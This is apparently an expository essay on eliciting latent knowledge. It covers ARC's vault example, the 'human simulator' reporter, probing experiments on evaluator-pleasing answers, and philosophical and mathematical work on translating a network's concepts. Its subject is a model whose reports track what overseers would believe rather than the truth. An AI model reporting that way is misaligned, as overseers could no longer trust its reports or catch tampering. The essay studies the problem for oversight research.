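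*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge) treats the human simulator as one example of a reporter that does its own reasoning instead of reading the predictor. The trouble comes from that reasoning rather than from any wish to please, because reasoning learned from human-level questions won't extend to harder ones, even if the predictor's model of the world does.

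Friedl, Ward and colleagues turned this into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which considers training that rewards an agent for matching an evaluator's best guess. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that scores as well as possible in all situations is an "evaluation simulator", their general term for the human simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce the simulator. The second theorem covers only methods that don't favour one agent over another when both behave equally well in training.

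The proofs assume that the agent and its developers share all their variables, so the ambiguity arises even without a mismatch of concepts. Developers could still try to get labels for cases that separate the two reporters, or to favour the translator on grounds other than its answers, but a mismatch obstructs both approaches.

### Better labels

ARC first tries to get better labels by having a person operate the vault and attempt to fool other people. The operator knows what really happened and supplies the labels. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could find. The operator exploits one, and an observer who checks only three others sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong, but one that simulates a more patient person, who checks all hundred flaws, gets it right. That reporter still fails when an attack depends on physics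 that no person understands.

AI assistants could teach people more physics, which would let people label more cases. But training a network to predict something may take far less computation than training one to explain it. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, with a system that could also explain why a given protein folds as it does. ARC wants a method that takes little more computation than training the predictor alone. With so little extra computation, the assistants could fail to teach people enough to keep up with what the predictor learns.

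A more speculative proposal, imitative generalization, skips the teaching. It searches for the change to the human net that would let people make the best predictions, then has them label cases using the improved net. This could work if the new net keeps the variables for diamonds and robbers and adds some about transistors. But in the worst case, the best net has none of the familiar variables. People could then use it to predict the video extremely well but be unable to label anything else, because they would again face the ontology identification problem of not knowing which part of the net was about the diamond.

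### Penalising the simulator

If labels can't separate the reporters, training could still penalise some other property of the simulator, most naturally its complexity. If the predictor had a variable for whether the diamond is in the vault, the translator would only have to copy it, while the simulator would need the whole human net and an inference procedure. Training that favoured simple reporters would then find the translator.

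A mismatch of concepts can make the translator more complex than the simulator. Suppose the predictor represents the room as quantum fields. The translator must get from fields to atoms, then to molecules, solid objects, and finally a diamond, and each extra layer makes it longer. The simulator stays the same length because it ignores everything in the predictor except the video and the actions. For a large enough predictor, the simulator may be simpler even if the reporter has to answer only one question.

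Christiano and colleagues doubt that real mismatches will look like the physics example. They also imagine an AI that predicts social change from principles that don't involve any individual's beliefs. They worry most about networks whose computations don't resemble anything a person would call an abstraction. Even a correct translation of those computations might have no short description.

Penalising computation time looks more promising. The predictor has already done its own inference, so the translator can reuse the results, while the simulator has to run inference in the human net for every question. But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, just reading the relevant ones may take longer than the human inference. So the penalty needs training cases in which human inference is very hard but translation still takes little computation. Difficulty alone isn't enough, because both reporters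 might fail on an encrypted message, for example. ARC couldn't rule out that a clever dataset would work.

A related penalty discourages the reporter from using the late stages of the predictor's computation. The predictor produces the finished video last, and an honest reporter should be able to answer before then. In the counterexample, a robber rigs the camera so that nobody will ever notice a theft, before deciding whether to steal. Once the camera is rigged, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not that it is safe. A reporter that answers yes as soon as either the diamond's safety or people's belief in it is certain will often finish before an honest one.

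A consistency check compares a reporter's answers across many cases. Two scenarios might have almost the same actions and video, but with tampering that is obvious in only one of them. A human simulator would report tampering only in that one, which people might find suspicious. To pass such checks, a bad reporter would have to make each answer fit with those it would give elsewhere, which could take more effort than answering honestly. ARC replies that people design the checks, so the effort needed to pass them depends mostly on the human net and may not grow with the predictor. For a large enough predictor, faking consistency could again take less effort than translating. Christiano and colleagues call this argument far from watertight, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

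### Easy cases in theory and practice

In one special case, labels for situations that people understand are enough to translate a network's features into human concepts. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers a linear translation, in which each human concept is a weighted sum of the network's features. The labeled situations then determine the weights, provided the situations are varied enough. With three features, for example, three independent situations are enough. But this variety may be hard to get. If the network also has a feature for what people will believe, that feature matches the truth in every situation that people understand, so those situations can't show how much weight to give the belief and how much to give the truth.

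Linear probes for truth have the same problem. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements also work well on logical combinations of them and on question answering. But it cautions that the probes probably detect the overlap between fact and widely accepted belief, because language models learn mostly from human-written text.

In the most relevant recent experiment, reported in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, using easy statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then tested the probe, along with methods that use no labels, on harder tasks. One task was to tell correct solutions to school mathematics problems from incorrect ones. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy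 when the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution, but usually less than 2 when the tense of a solution was changed. Another task used statements from a fact-checking website. Even when the prompt asked about factual correctness, the answers of nearly every method, including the probe, matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. The experiment shows that a probe trained on easy cases can miss the truth when something else is more prominent in the activations. It is weaker evidence about ARC's reporters, because the team didn't test any fine-tuned ones, and a model this small may not have learned whether many of the political statements are true.

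In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a model with prompts that each stated how suggestible its evaluator was. The model judged proposed answers to one-digit sums, and accepting a wrong answer earned between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reward for rejecting it. When the prompt described an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all, a description never used in training, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. However, three of the nine runs didn't improve, and the task was one that anyone can check. The method also requires developers to know how their evaluators go wrong.

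### What the problem takes for granted

ARC assumes that the predictor represents the diamond in some form. Christiano and colleagues list signs of knowledge but don't define it. For instance, some feature of the predictor's computation should vary reliably with the fact in question and help the predictor make better predictions.

In a later discussion, ARC clarified that an AI with a mismatched ontology may still have the human concept. ARC assumes that a correct translation exists and that the AI could find it fairly easily, much as a physicist can switch between quantum fields and tables, so its problem leaves out concepts that can't be translated at all. ARC worries that if simulating a person is simpler than translating or gets a lower loss, training may produce a simulator, however easy the translation would have been.

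The assumption could still fail. A predictor trained on video needs to represent only what affects the video, and the Othello models that Vafa and colleagues tested often got the legal moves right while getting the board wrong. If a robber has permanently rigged the camera, the theft may never affect the video, so the predictor may not compute whether it happens. But the rigging does affect the video, so a reporter could still disclose it, and that would be enough for people to reject the plan.

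### Would automatic identification prove too much?

Some critics suspect that no automatic method can be guaranteed to work. They consider a yes-or-no question, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, and an easy set of cases that people answer perfectly. Given a predictor and labels from the easy set, the method must return a reporter that never answers yes when the truth is no. The reporter must also answer yes in at least one case outside the easy set, or it would add nothing to what people can already do.

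These two requirements allow people to apply the method repeatedly. Because the guarantee makes the new yes trustworthy, they can add that case to the labelled ones, train another predictor and run the method again. If they could always find a predictor that computes something useful for the remaining cases, the process would continue until it covered every case, and a narrow set of labels would have produced a reporter that is right about everything.

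The critics found no formal contradiction in this, but they think it can't be right, because extending a concept to strange new cases depends on what people value. Surgery that turned a dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules, would leave it looking healthy, but it would starve because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. A reporter that calls the mirrored diamond "in the vault" but doesn't call the mirrored dog "healthy" seems to need information about what people want from diamonds and dogs. The labels didn't contain that information because they were answers to plain factual questions.

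One reply is that the argument moves from cases where the question has a clear answer to cases where its meaning is in doubt, while ARC asks for answers only in the clear cases. A reporter could answer "ambiguous" if the diamond had turned to dust, and a planner could choose plans that keep the diamond unambiguously safe. The critics answer that recognising an ambiguous case also requires knowledge of people's values. The dog example supports this to some extent, since someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would call the dog healthy without hesitation. But that person could also ask whether the dog will be able to eat, and that question has a clear answer.

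Another reply is that the missing information comes from the assumptions. Assuming that a useful predictor is available at every round, for every remaining case, already assumes that the world and the training process will supply whatever the labels lack. The critics admit that they have no theory of when such predictors exist, and they haven't shown that the process would reach the end. The process also depends heavily on the guarantee being perfect, although they suspect that a weaker one would be enough. If each round had an independent 1% chance of adding a wrong label, the chance of at least one wrong label after 100 rounds would be about 63%. A very reliable but imperfect method could therefore be useful for a few steps beyond the easy set without leading to a reporter that is right about everything.

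## Can translation between two conceptual schemes fail in principle?

ARC assumes that a correct translation from the network's concepts into human ones exists. Philosophers debated such assumptions long before large neural networks existed, usually when discussing distant peoples or scientists of the past. They used the term "conceptual scheme", which means roughly an ontology together with the beliefs that give its terms their use. Some held that one scheme might have no translation into another, and others replied that nobody could make sense of this idea. Another worry is that a scheme might have too many translations, with no basis for choosing between them.

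### One word, several translations

In 1960 the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who has to translate an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit" as a guess, then tests it by asking "Gavagai?" in many situations and noting whether the speaker agrees. Even recognising agreement takes guesswork. If the usual answers are "evet" and "yok", the linguist can repeat the speaker's own remarks as questions, and the more common answer probably means "yes".

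Quine defined the stimulus meaning of a sentence as two sets of stimulations, those that would prompt a speaker to agree with it and those that would prompt the speaker to disagree. A stimulation is a pattern at the senses, so a convincing fake rabbit has the same effect as a real one. "Gavagai" and "Rabbit", taken as whole sentences, can have the same stimulus meaning, but the word "gavagai" could still refer to rabbits, rabbit stages (brief slices of a rabbit's life), or undetached rabbit parts. Whenever one of these is in view, so are the others, and pointing at one also points at the others.

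Asking whether this is the same gavagai as that one does not settle whether gavagais are whole animals or stages of animals, because the linguist also has to translate the expression for sameness. Suppose the linguist points at one rabbit twice, a minute apart, and asks this using a native expression that seems to mean "is the same as". The speaker agrees. The two pointings picked out different stages, so gavagais would seem to be whole animals. But the expression might mean "is a stage of the same animal as", and the speaker would then agree even if gavagais were stages. The linguist can therefore change the translation of "gavagai" and still account for the speaker's answer by also changing the translation of the expression for sameness.

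Quine thought that such changes could run through a whole language and produce two complete manuals of translation. Both would fit everything the speaker would say in any situation, yet they would give incompatible translations of countless sentences. According to this thesis, which he called the indeterminacy of translation, there is no fact about which manual is right, not even one that the linguist can't discover.

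Stimulus meanings stay fixed, and so does negation, since an expression that turns sentences people accept into sentences they reject must mean "not". Quine also accepted that people's concepts really differ. He mentions islanders who reportedly call pelicans their half-brothers. These islanders have a short sentence they accept when shown either a half-brother or a pelican, and presumably no equally short one for half-brothers alone. An outsider can state this difference exactly, just as they can describe the grouping of Othello boards by their legal next moves.

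The thesis is more convincing for single words than for whole sentences. Quine could show how a different translation of "gavagai" can be offset by a different translation of "same", but he admitted that he couldn't produce two rival manuals for a real language, because writing the second would mean doing the entire translation again. In practice, linguists assume that short words refer to whole, conspicuous objects, which rules out translating "gavagai" as "rabbit part". Quine accepted this assumption as a rule of thumb, but not as a law about how people speak.

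### "Mass" before and after Einstein

Two works of 1962 argued that a term in one scientific theory may have no translation at all in the theory that replaces it. Feyerabend (1962), in *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism*, called two theories incommensurable if the main concepts of one can't be defined in the basic terms of the other or linked to them by a true empirical statement. In Newton's physics, the mass of a body is a property of the body alone and doesn't depend on its motion. In the version of relativity that Feyerabend discusses, mass is a relation between a body and a coordinate system, because it grows with the body's speed v in that system:

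m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here m₀ is the rest mass and c is the speed of light. At the Earth's orbital speed, about 30 kilometres per second, mass increases by about five parts in a billion, so measurements of the two kinds of mass agree. Feyerabend denied that these measurements are of the same thing. He argued that any exact definition of the classical concept in relativistic terms would imply that light travels infinitely fast.

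The usual reply is that Newton's theory is a special case of Einstein's. A physicist can start from the laws of relativity, add the condition that (v/c)² is far below 1, and derive equations that look exactly like Newton's. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) called this derivation spurious because the symbols still stand for Einstein's space, time and mass. Newton's mass is conserved, for example, while Einstein's can turn into energy. Kuhn accepted that the argument explains why Newton's laws had worked so well and entitles a driver to act as though the universe were Newtonian.

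De Blanc's agent, which had to keep a region at a certain temperature, would have met a similar difficulty. Thermodynamics defines the ratio of two temperatures by the heat that a reversible engine absorbs at one and gives up at the other, and requires this ratio to be the same whatever the engine is made of. Feyerabend pointed out that these requirements together imply the strict second law of thermodynamics. The kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of molecules, permits small fluctuations that the strict law forbids, so nothing in it satisfies the old definition exactly. Translation fails more completely for the medieval concept of impetus, a force inside a moving body that kept it moving. In Newton's physics a body needs no force to keep a constant velocity, so "impetus" refers to nothing, like "ghosts" in Wentworth's example.

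Feyerabend's standard counts both temperature and impetus as failures, which seems too strict for translating goals. A thermostat that tracks the average energy of molecules will satisfy people who wanted a warm room, but a machine built to maximise impetus would have no real quantity to maximise. "Mass" is an intermediate case. A goal stated in Newton's terms could refer to either rest mass (m₀) or relativistic mass, although physicists today mostly use the word for m₀. The two agree at everyday speeds and differ by a factor of two at about 87% of the speed of light. Newton's theory doesn't determine which one the goal refers to, which is the same problem as in the carbon-14 case.

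Pärnpuu treats incommensurability as one hard case among changes in a model's granularity, which also include simpler reductions. Kuhn's claim of incommensurability may also have been narrower than is often assumed. McDowell (2025) argues that it was always a local thesis, and that Kuhn's later, more modest statements developed the original idea rather than weakening it.

### Could anyone recognise an untranslatable scheme?

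The best-known attack on the idea of mutually untranslatable conceptual schemes is *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson 1974). Davidson, a student of Quine's, began by noting that the standard examples of such schemes are described in the very language they supposedly can't be translated into. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf held that Hopi and English could not be calibrated with each other, but he used English to explain what Hopi sentences meant. Kuhn used the language of the science after a revolution to describe the science before it.

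Davidson identified a conceptual scheme with a set of languages that translate into one another. A wholly alien scheme would then be a language with no significant part that translates into ours. To make sense of this, we need a way to tell that something is a language without translating it. Davidson found two proposals in the literature, that a language organises the world or experience and that it fits one or the other.

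He rejected the first because nobody can organise a single object. Organising a closet means arranging the shoes and shirts in it, and a request to organise the closet itself without touching them would make no sense. Two languages can sort things differently, but to say so we have to pick out the things that both of them sort, which means the languages share much of an ontology.

The second proposal fails less obviously. A theory that fits all possible evidence, past and future, is true, so the alien scheme has to be "largely true but not translatable". Davidson concluded that this description has no clear content, because we can't understand truth in a language independently of translating it. He relied on the logician Alfred Tarski's test, which requires a theory of truth for German to yield statements such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The right-hand side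 translates the sentence quoted on the left.

A chain of translations doesn't help show that a language is untranslatable. Suppose Saturnian can be translated into English and Plutonian into Saturnian, but Plutonian can't be translated into English. Davidson asked how we would know that the Saturnian was translating Plutonian. Only the Saturnian could tell us so, and we would begin to doubt that we had translated that statement correctly.

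Davidson's treatment of partial failure is more useful for interpreting networks. If a friend watches a ketch sail by and says "Look at that handsome yawl", the friend may have misidentified the boat or may use "yawl" for what others call a ketch. If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, the second is more likely. An interpreter has to work out beliefs and meanings together, and can't start without assuming that the speaker is right about most things. Davidson called this assumption charity and thought it unavoidable. Because most of the translation succeeds, the interpreter can locate and make sense of the places where it fails. But charity also means that no evidence can force us to say that a difference lies in a speaker's concepts rather than in the speaker's beliefs. Davidson concluded that if we can't say that schemes differ, we can't say that everyone shares one either.

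Defenders of Kuhn replied that Davidson had attacked a broader claim than Kuhn's. According to Sankey, a philosopher of science, Davidson and Hilary Putnam mistook a failure to translate between two theories' specialized vocabularies for a failure to translate into a language as a whole. Modern English contains far more than the vocabulary of modern physics, and a historian can use the rest of it to explain what an older theory's terms meant.

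In 1983, Kuhn answered by distinguishing between translating a language and interpreting it (Melogno 2020). Before the chemical revolution, chemists explained the qualities of substances by a few "principles", one of which was phlogiston. No single modern word can replace "principle" throughout their writings, and using different words in different places makes the text incoherent. A modern reader can still learn what the word meant and then follow the text. A Davidsonian would reply that anyone who can explain in English what the chemists claimed has translated them. The two sides seem to disagree mostly about whether to call this translation. Either way, the reader had to learn something new first, so a method that only matches a network's features to existing words would fail in a similar case.

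The philosopher Thomas Nagel went further and defended the view that some concepts are permanently beyond human reach. Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, describes his argument as starting from people who stay at the mental age of nine all their lives and can't grasp some things that other adults understand. We can imagine beings who understand things we can't grasp in the same way, and Nagel thinks it would be odd if the universe contained only what creatures like us could conceive. Edward objects that Nagel only explains why this view is natural and doesn't answer Davidson's reasons for departing from it.

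That objection is fair to Nagel, but neural networks weaken Davidson's reasons. He needed a sign of a working scheme that doesn't depend on translation, and a network that keeps predicting new data correctly provides one. Davidson could deny that a mere predictor has beliefs or concepts, since he tied both to interpretable speech. Engineers could agree not to use those words and still have the same problem, because something inside the network would track the world well enough to guide successful plans, and people couldn't interpret it.

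### Interpretations that fit for the wrong reason

Nelson Goodman's example of "grue", from the 1950s, shows how two concepts can agree on every case examined so far. For some future date t, a thing is grue if somebody examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same observations therefore support both the prediction that emeralds first examined after t will be green and the prediction that they will be blue.

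"Grue" seems contrived because its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied that this depends on which predicates one starts with. Let "bleen" apply to things examined before t that are blue and to other things that are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise, and would find our word contrived. We can't use simplicity of definition to choose between them until we have chosen a language. Goodman's answer was that we project the predicates that people have successfully projected in the past.

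ARC's human simulator closely resembles grue because it agrees with the direct translator on every case that people label correctly. As with grue, which of the two is simpler depends on the language used to describe them, which here consists of the predictor's own variables.

From the late 1970s onwards, Putnam argued that even the complete set of true sentences does not determine what any word refers to. Suppose, for example, that the only objects are a diamond, a camera and a thief. The diamond and the camera are in the vault, and the thief is outside. Now reinterpret the words so that "the diamond" refers to the camera, "the camera" to the thief and "the thief" to the diamond. Reinterpret "in the vault" as well, so that it applies to the camera and the thief.

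| Sentence | Ordinary reading | Shifted reading |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in the vault | True, about the diamond | True, about the camera |
| The camera is in the vault | True, about the camera | True, about the thief |
| The thief is in the vault | False, about the thief | False, about the diamond |

Every sentence keeps its truth value. The reinterpretation works for any number of objects and predicates, and it still works when the thief gets in, provided the predicate shifts in the same way. One objection is that "diamond" refers to diamonds because diamonds cause people to use the word. Putnam answered that this only adds another sentence to the theory, and that the words in that sentence, including "cause", can be shifted in the same way.

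David Lewis replied in the 1980s that a constraint on reference is a condition that reference meets or fails to meet regardless of what we say about it, rather than another sentence to interpret. He proposed that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that they mark real similarities between things, and that a correct interpretation has to balance fit with what speakers say against the naturalness of what it takes them to be talking about. Green is more natural than grue, and being in the vault is more natural than being an object whose predecessor in an arbitrary list is in the vault. Lewis measured a property's naturalness roughly by the length of its definition in terms of the perfectly natural properties, which he expected physics to discover.

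This blocks the shifted reading if there are such properties, which Goodman would have denied. But it is a claim about what words mean, so it doesn't guarantee that a learner will settle on the natural property. The natural abstraction hypothesis adds the claim that many kinds of learner do. Lewis's measure also doesn't help much with concepts shaped by human interests. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* suggests that many human categories may be parochial, because people's needs and brain structure determine what they find salient. "Healthy", applied to a dog whose molecules are all mirror images, may be an example.

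### When the speaker is a network

Quine let his linguist observe only what reaches the speaker's senses and what the speaker does. He thought it would be wrong to look inside the speaker's head even if it were possible, because he wanted to capture the usage a community shares, not one person's wiring. People who interpret a network don't have that reason to avoid looking inside. They can record every activation, change one and watch what follows. Quine defined stimulus meaning by how a speaker would answer just before and just after a stimulation. A human speaker who is asked both times remembers the first question, whereas a network can be restarted from exactly the same state as often as its interpreters like. They can also train a second network on different data and see which concepts change.

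This access would settle some questions that the linguist can't. Suppose a network predicts films of rabbits. It might keep a single record for each animal and keep updating it while the animal is behind a bush, and editing the record might change where the network predicts the animal will emerge. "Rabbit" would then describe the record better than "view of a rabbit". A network working frame by frame would need only the views. Quine could still correctly say that the record stands for a connected series of rabbit stages, but the two descriptions convert into each other without loss, so it hardly matters which one an overseer uses.

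Quine granted that a bilingual person has a private scheme of translation stored in their nervous system, but answered that another bilingual could have an incompatible scheme while speaking both languages in the same way. This is a good answer to someone who wants the meaning of a public language. An overseer, however, wants to know what one particular network has inferred, and two networks that behave alike but compute differently may need different translations.

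Even complete knowledge of a network's internals may not settle what the network represents. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply to neural networks a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about brains. A certain activation occurs when an animal sees a dog, and occasionally when it sees a horse in poor light. The activation might represent dogs and sometimes misfire, or it might correctly represent dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light. Correlation can't settle which, because the activation correlates even better with the second than with the first, and it also correlates with the pattern of light on the retina. Landau and Keren conclude that similar activations in two networks aren't enough to show what either network represents.

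Landau and Keren draw on teleosemantics, the view that a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking. Classical versions derive that function from evolution, which networks lack. Davidson's Swampman, a perfect copy of a person created when lightning strikes a swamp, raises the same difficulty because it has no evolutionary history. The philosopher Nicholas Shea answers that learning and feedback can also give a state a function. Landau and Keren therefore recommend studying how later parts of a network use a state. Researchers did this with Othello-GPT when they altered its representation of a square and checked the predicted moves. But function still can't separate a diamond from a fake if the difference never affects the video, because training did not reward the predictor in the vault for telling them apart.

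Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), give even more importance to what lies outside the system. They start from externalism, the view that a word's meaning depends partly on its history and on the speaker's surroundings. Many philosophers hold this view about human language. Cappelen and Dever want to remove the features of theories of meaning that apply only to humans and apply the rest to machines. Their main example is a network that scores applicants for credit, and they argue that nobody could tell what its output means by studying its internals alone. Othello illustrates why they may be right. If people somewhere played a different game with exactly the same structure, a network trained on their records could have the same weights as Othello-GPT and still be about something other than discs.

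David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is more hopeful about working from the computation. He asks interpreters to find a system's propositional attitudes, such as its beliefs, goals and degrees of confidence. His central challenge is "thought logging", which means keeping a running record of these attitudes. He treats it as a successor to the project of Davidson and Lewis, who asked how to work out what a person believes and means from the facts about that person. A probe can find "diamond" active in a network without showing whether the network believes that a diamond is present, is considering the possibility, or expects somebody to say so. A thought log would have to distinguish these cases, which would require a theory of what gives an internal state its content.

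Putnam's argument has also reappeared as an objection to ARC's reporter. One critic describes training as a search for an interpretation of the predictor that makes the teacher's answers come out true. The loss doesn't require that interpretation to be the intended one. A reporter could attach "diamond" to the predictor's representation of eggs if that fitted the answers better. Logicians have known since Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929 how to construct an interpretation that makes any consistent set of sentences in standard first-order logic true. In the extreme case, a reporter might learn to construct such an interpretation from the predictor's parameters. Its answers would then be true of the predictor in the logician's sense but useless to the people in charge of the vault.

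A short map that fits many labels probably doesn't fit by luck. Suppose the labels are 1,000 yes-or-no answers, and a scrambled map matches each one independently with probability 1/2. It then matches them all with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Fewer than 2⁹⁰¹ maps can be written in 900 bits or less, so the chance that any scrambled map that short fits all the labels is below 2⁻⁹⁹. A short map may still fit for the wrong reason, since a map that predicts what the teacher would say also fits.

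The same critic makes two proposals. The first is to train the reporter on the judgements of experts who have examined selected parts of the network. The experts would need to be able to interpret those parts, and the reporter would learn their mistakes. The second is to trace each of the network's terms from the point in training where it first appears. This borrows from the view that "Neptune" refers to Neptune partly because astronomers gave the planet that name in 1846 and later speakers inherited it. It relies on access to the learner's history that no field linguist has.

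### Missing, rival and overlong translations

A term cannot be translated when nothing in the other scheme serves the same function. "Impetus" has no counterpart in Newton's physics, and "principle" has none in modern chemistry. These failures affect only some terms, and people have worked around them by learning the old concepts. None of the arguments above shows that learning must always work. Davidson's comes closest, but it concerns what we could recognise as a language, and a network can be useful or dangerous without having a language.

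Rival translations are a different problem, and "gavagai" and "grue" are different versions of it. Translating "gavagai" as "rabbit" and translating it as "rabbit stage" both fit everything a speaker could ever do, so no behavioural experiment could decide between them, and the choice usually makes no practical difference. Mixing two translation manuals, however, can lead to mistakes. Suppose an agent's goal is to have as many gavagais as possible. Under one manual, this means having many rabbits. Under the other, "gavagai" means a rabbit stage, but the native counting words count the animals that the stages belong to, so the best plan is the same. Someone who took "gavagai" from the second manual and the counting words from the first would count rabbit stages, and would think that one long-lived rabbit was as good as several short-lived ones. Quine also allowed that rival manuals could give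 opposite answers to a question that no possible observation bears on, in which case an overseer would have no way to choose between them.

A network that has learned "green" would behave differently from one that has learned "grue", but only in cases that nobody has examined yet. There is a fact about which one a network has learned, and the right test would reveal it. Direct translation and human simulation differ in the same way, which makes them more dangerous than the rival translations in Quine's rabbit example, but also easier to investigate. The difficulty is producing a revealing case before one arises on its own.

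A correct translation can also be too long for anyone to follow. Edward describes a child who knows the rules of chess and asks why a player has resigned. The answer is that the opponent could force checkmate in four moves. The child has every concept in this explanation, such as king, move and checkmate, but still can't follow it. If the losing side had 30 legal replies at each of its three turns, a full explanation would cover 30³, or 27,000, lines of play. Edward uses the case to show that Davidson could be right about concepts even if some truths remained beyond human understanding. The chain from quantum fields to a diamond may be similar, in that people could understand each step but nobody could grasp the whole. Overseers would not be helpless, because a person can check any one of the 27,000 lines without holding the others in mind, but a single unchecked reply could be the one that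 prevents checkmate.

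## Under what conditions is translation guaranteed?

Quine and Davidson argued about translation in general, but an engineer needs to know whether a specific concept will translate into a specific model. Mathematics can sometimes settle this, given assumptions about both models. The most developed attempt comes from a research programme based on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth started around 2020. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on the programme.

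### Three claims in one hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis starts with Wentworth's claim that a few numbers can usually summarize whatever information in one chunk of the world matters far away. He describes such a summary as an abstraction. A rotating gear, for example, contains an astronomical number of atoms, but someone standing a few feet away can predict almost everything about its effects from its speed, its position and a few other numbers. Wentworth argues that science could hardly work if such summaries usually needed many numbers.

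It adds the claims that many kinds of learners come to use the same summaries and that most human concepts are summaries of this kind. These claims can fail separately. If the world had good summaries but learners used others, each network would need its own translation. If learners used the same summaries but human concepts were peculiar to humans, people could translate one network's concepts into another's but not into their own.

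*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), the most thorough critique of the programme, divides the hypothesis further into nine claims. One easily overlooked claim is that natural abstractions form a roughly discrete set. A gear has a speed ω and a temperature T, but a learner could instead track the mixture ωᵃTᵇ for any numbers a and b. If every such mixture were as good as the originals, two learners would almost never choose the same one.

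Wentworth's early argument for the claim about the world was the telephone theorem, named after the children's game. It concerns a chain of variables in which each depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. Information about the start of the chain that is lost to noise cannot be recovered further along, so the amount must eventually level off. From then on, each variable passes what remains to the next almost without error.

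Chan and colleagues wrote out a full proof, but objected that the theorem doesn't show that the surviving information fits into a few numbers, which is the point of the claim Wentworth had described as basically proven. Wentworth conceded that he had been overexcited. Chan and colleagues also objected that the theorem concerns infinite distances, and that most useful abstractions wouldn't survive to the end of the chain. A gear's speed, for example, matters across a room but not in another galaxy. Wentworth agreed, and later found the finite case harder than he had expected.

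### The theorem

In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell drop the chain and ask directly when one agent's concept must be expressible in another's terms. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, and two observables, X₁ and X₂, which might be two regions of space or two periods of time. The agents assign the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂, but may explain the observables with different latent variables, Λᴬ for Alice and Λᴮ for Bob.

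Each latent has to account for the whole connection between the observables. Once an agent knows its value, learning X₁ gives no further help in predicting X₂:

P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) P(x₂ | λ).

Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation. For example, the bias of a loaded die mediates between two batches of rolls, because someone who knew the bias would learn nothing about one batch from the other.

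Alice wants a guarantee that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, so that anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could work out the value of hers. She wants it to hold whatever latent Bob uses, provided that his latent also mediates. The theorem states that she has this guarantee exactly when her latent meets a further condition, redundancy, which requires each observable alone to reveal its value:

Λᴬ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

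The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is roughly redundant in this sense, since any small patch of the bicycle's frame shows it. A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent.

The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Temperature is redundant because any small chunk of the gas is enough to measure it, and every chunk gives almost the same value. Temperature also mediates between chunks that aren't too close together, because molecular collisions quickly scramble everything else. Once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk give no information about the details of another. If Bob explains the resemblance between chunks with an entirely different latent, the value of his latent must still determine the temperature.

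To see why, suppose Alice's latent is natural, so it equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Bob agrees with her about the probabilities of the observables, so these two quantities are always equal in his model too. Given any value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂), because each depends on only one observable. But two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. If each were 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, for example, they would differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is zero only when p is 0 or 1. Each value of Bob's latent therefore goes with exactly one value of Alice's, so hers is a function of his.

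For the converse, suppose Alice has the guarantee against every latent Bob might use. Bob could use X₁. Once X₁ is known, it no longer varies, so it is independent of X₂ and satisfies mediation. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also have used X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too. Her latent therefore satisfies redundancy, and since it already satisfies mediation, it is natural.

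This result is useful because Alice can check both conditions in her own model, without looking inside Bob's. De Blanc's method needed a full list of the states in both models. The guarantee runs in only one direction, because Bob's latent may contain much that Alice's lacks, but if both latents are natural, each is a function of the other. The converse relies on a Bob who uses a raw observation as his latent and so has hardly formed a concept. If such agents could be ruled out, a weaker condition than redundancy might be enough.

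### What a perfect predictor has to contain

The first half of the proof does not use the fact that Alice's latent mediates, so it applies to any quantity that each observable reveals on its own. For example, suppose a neural network reads X₁ and gives exactly the right probabilities for X₂, and everything it uses from X₁ passes through a middle layer. The activations in that layer then mediate between X₁ and X₂, so they must determine every quantity that can be recovered from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

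This gives some support to ARC's assumption that the predictor in its vault example represents the diamond. It gives none when the camera is permanently rigged and the video doesn't reveal the theft.

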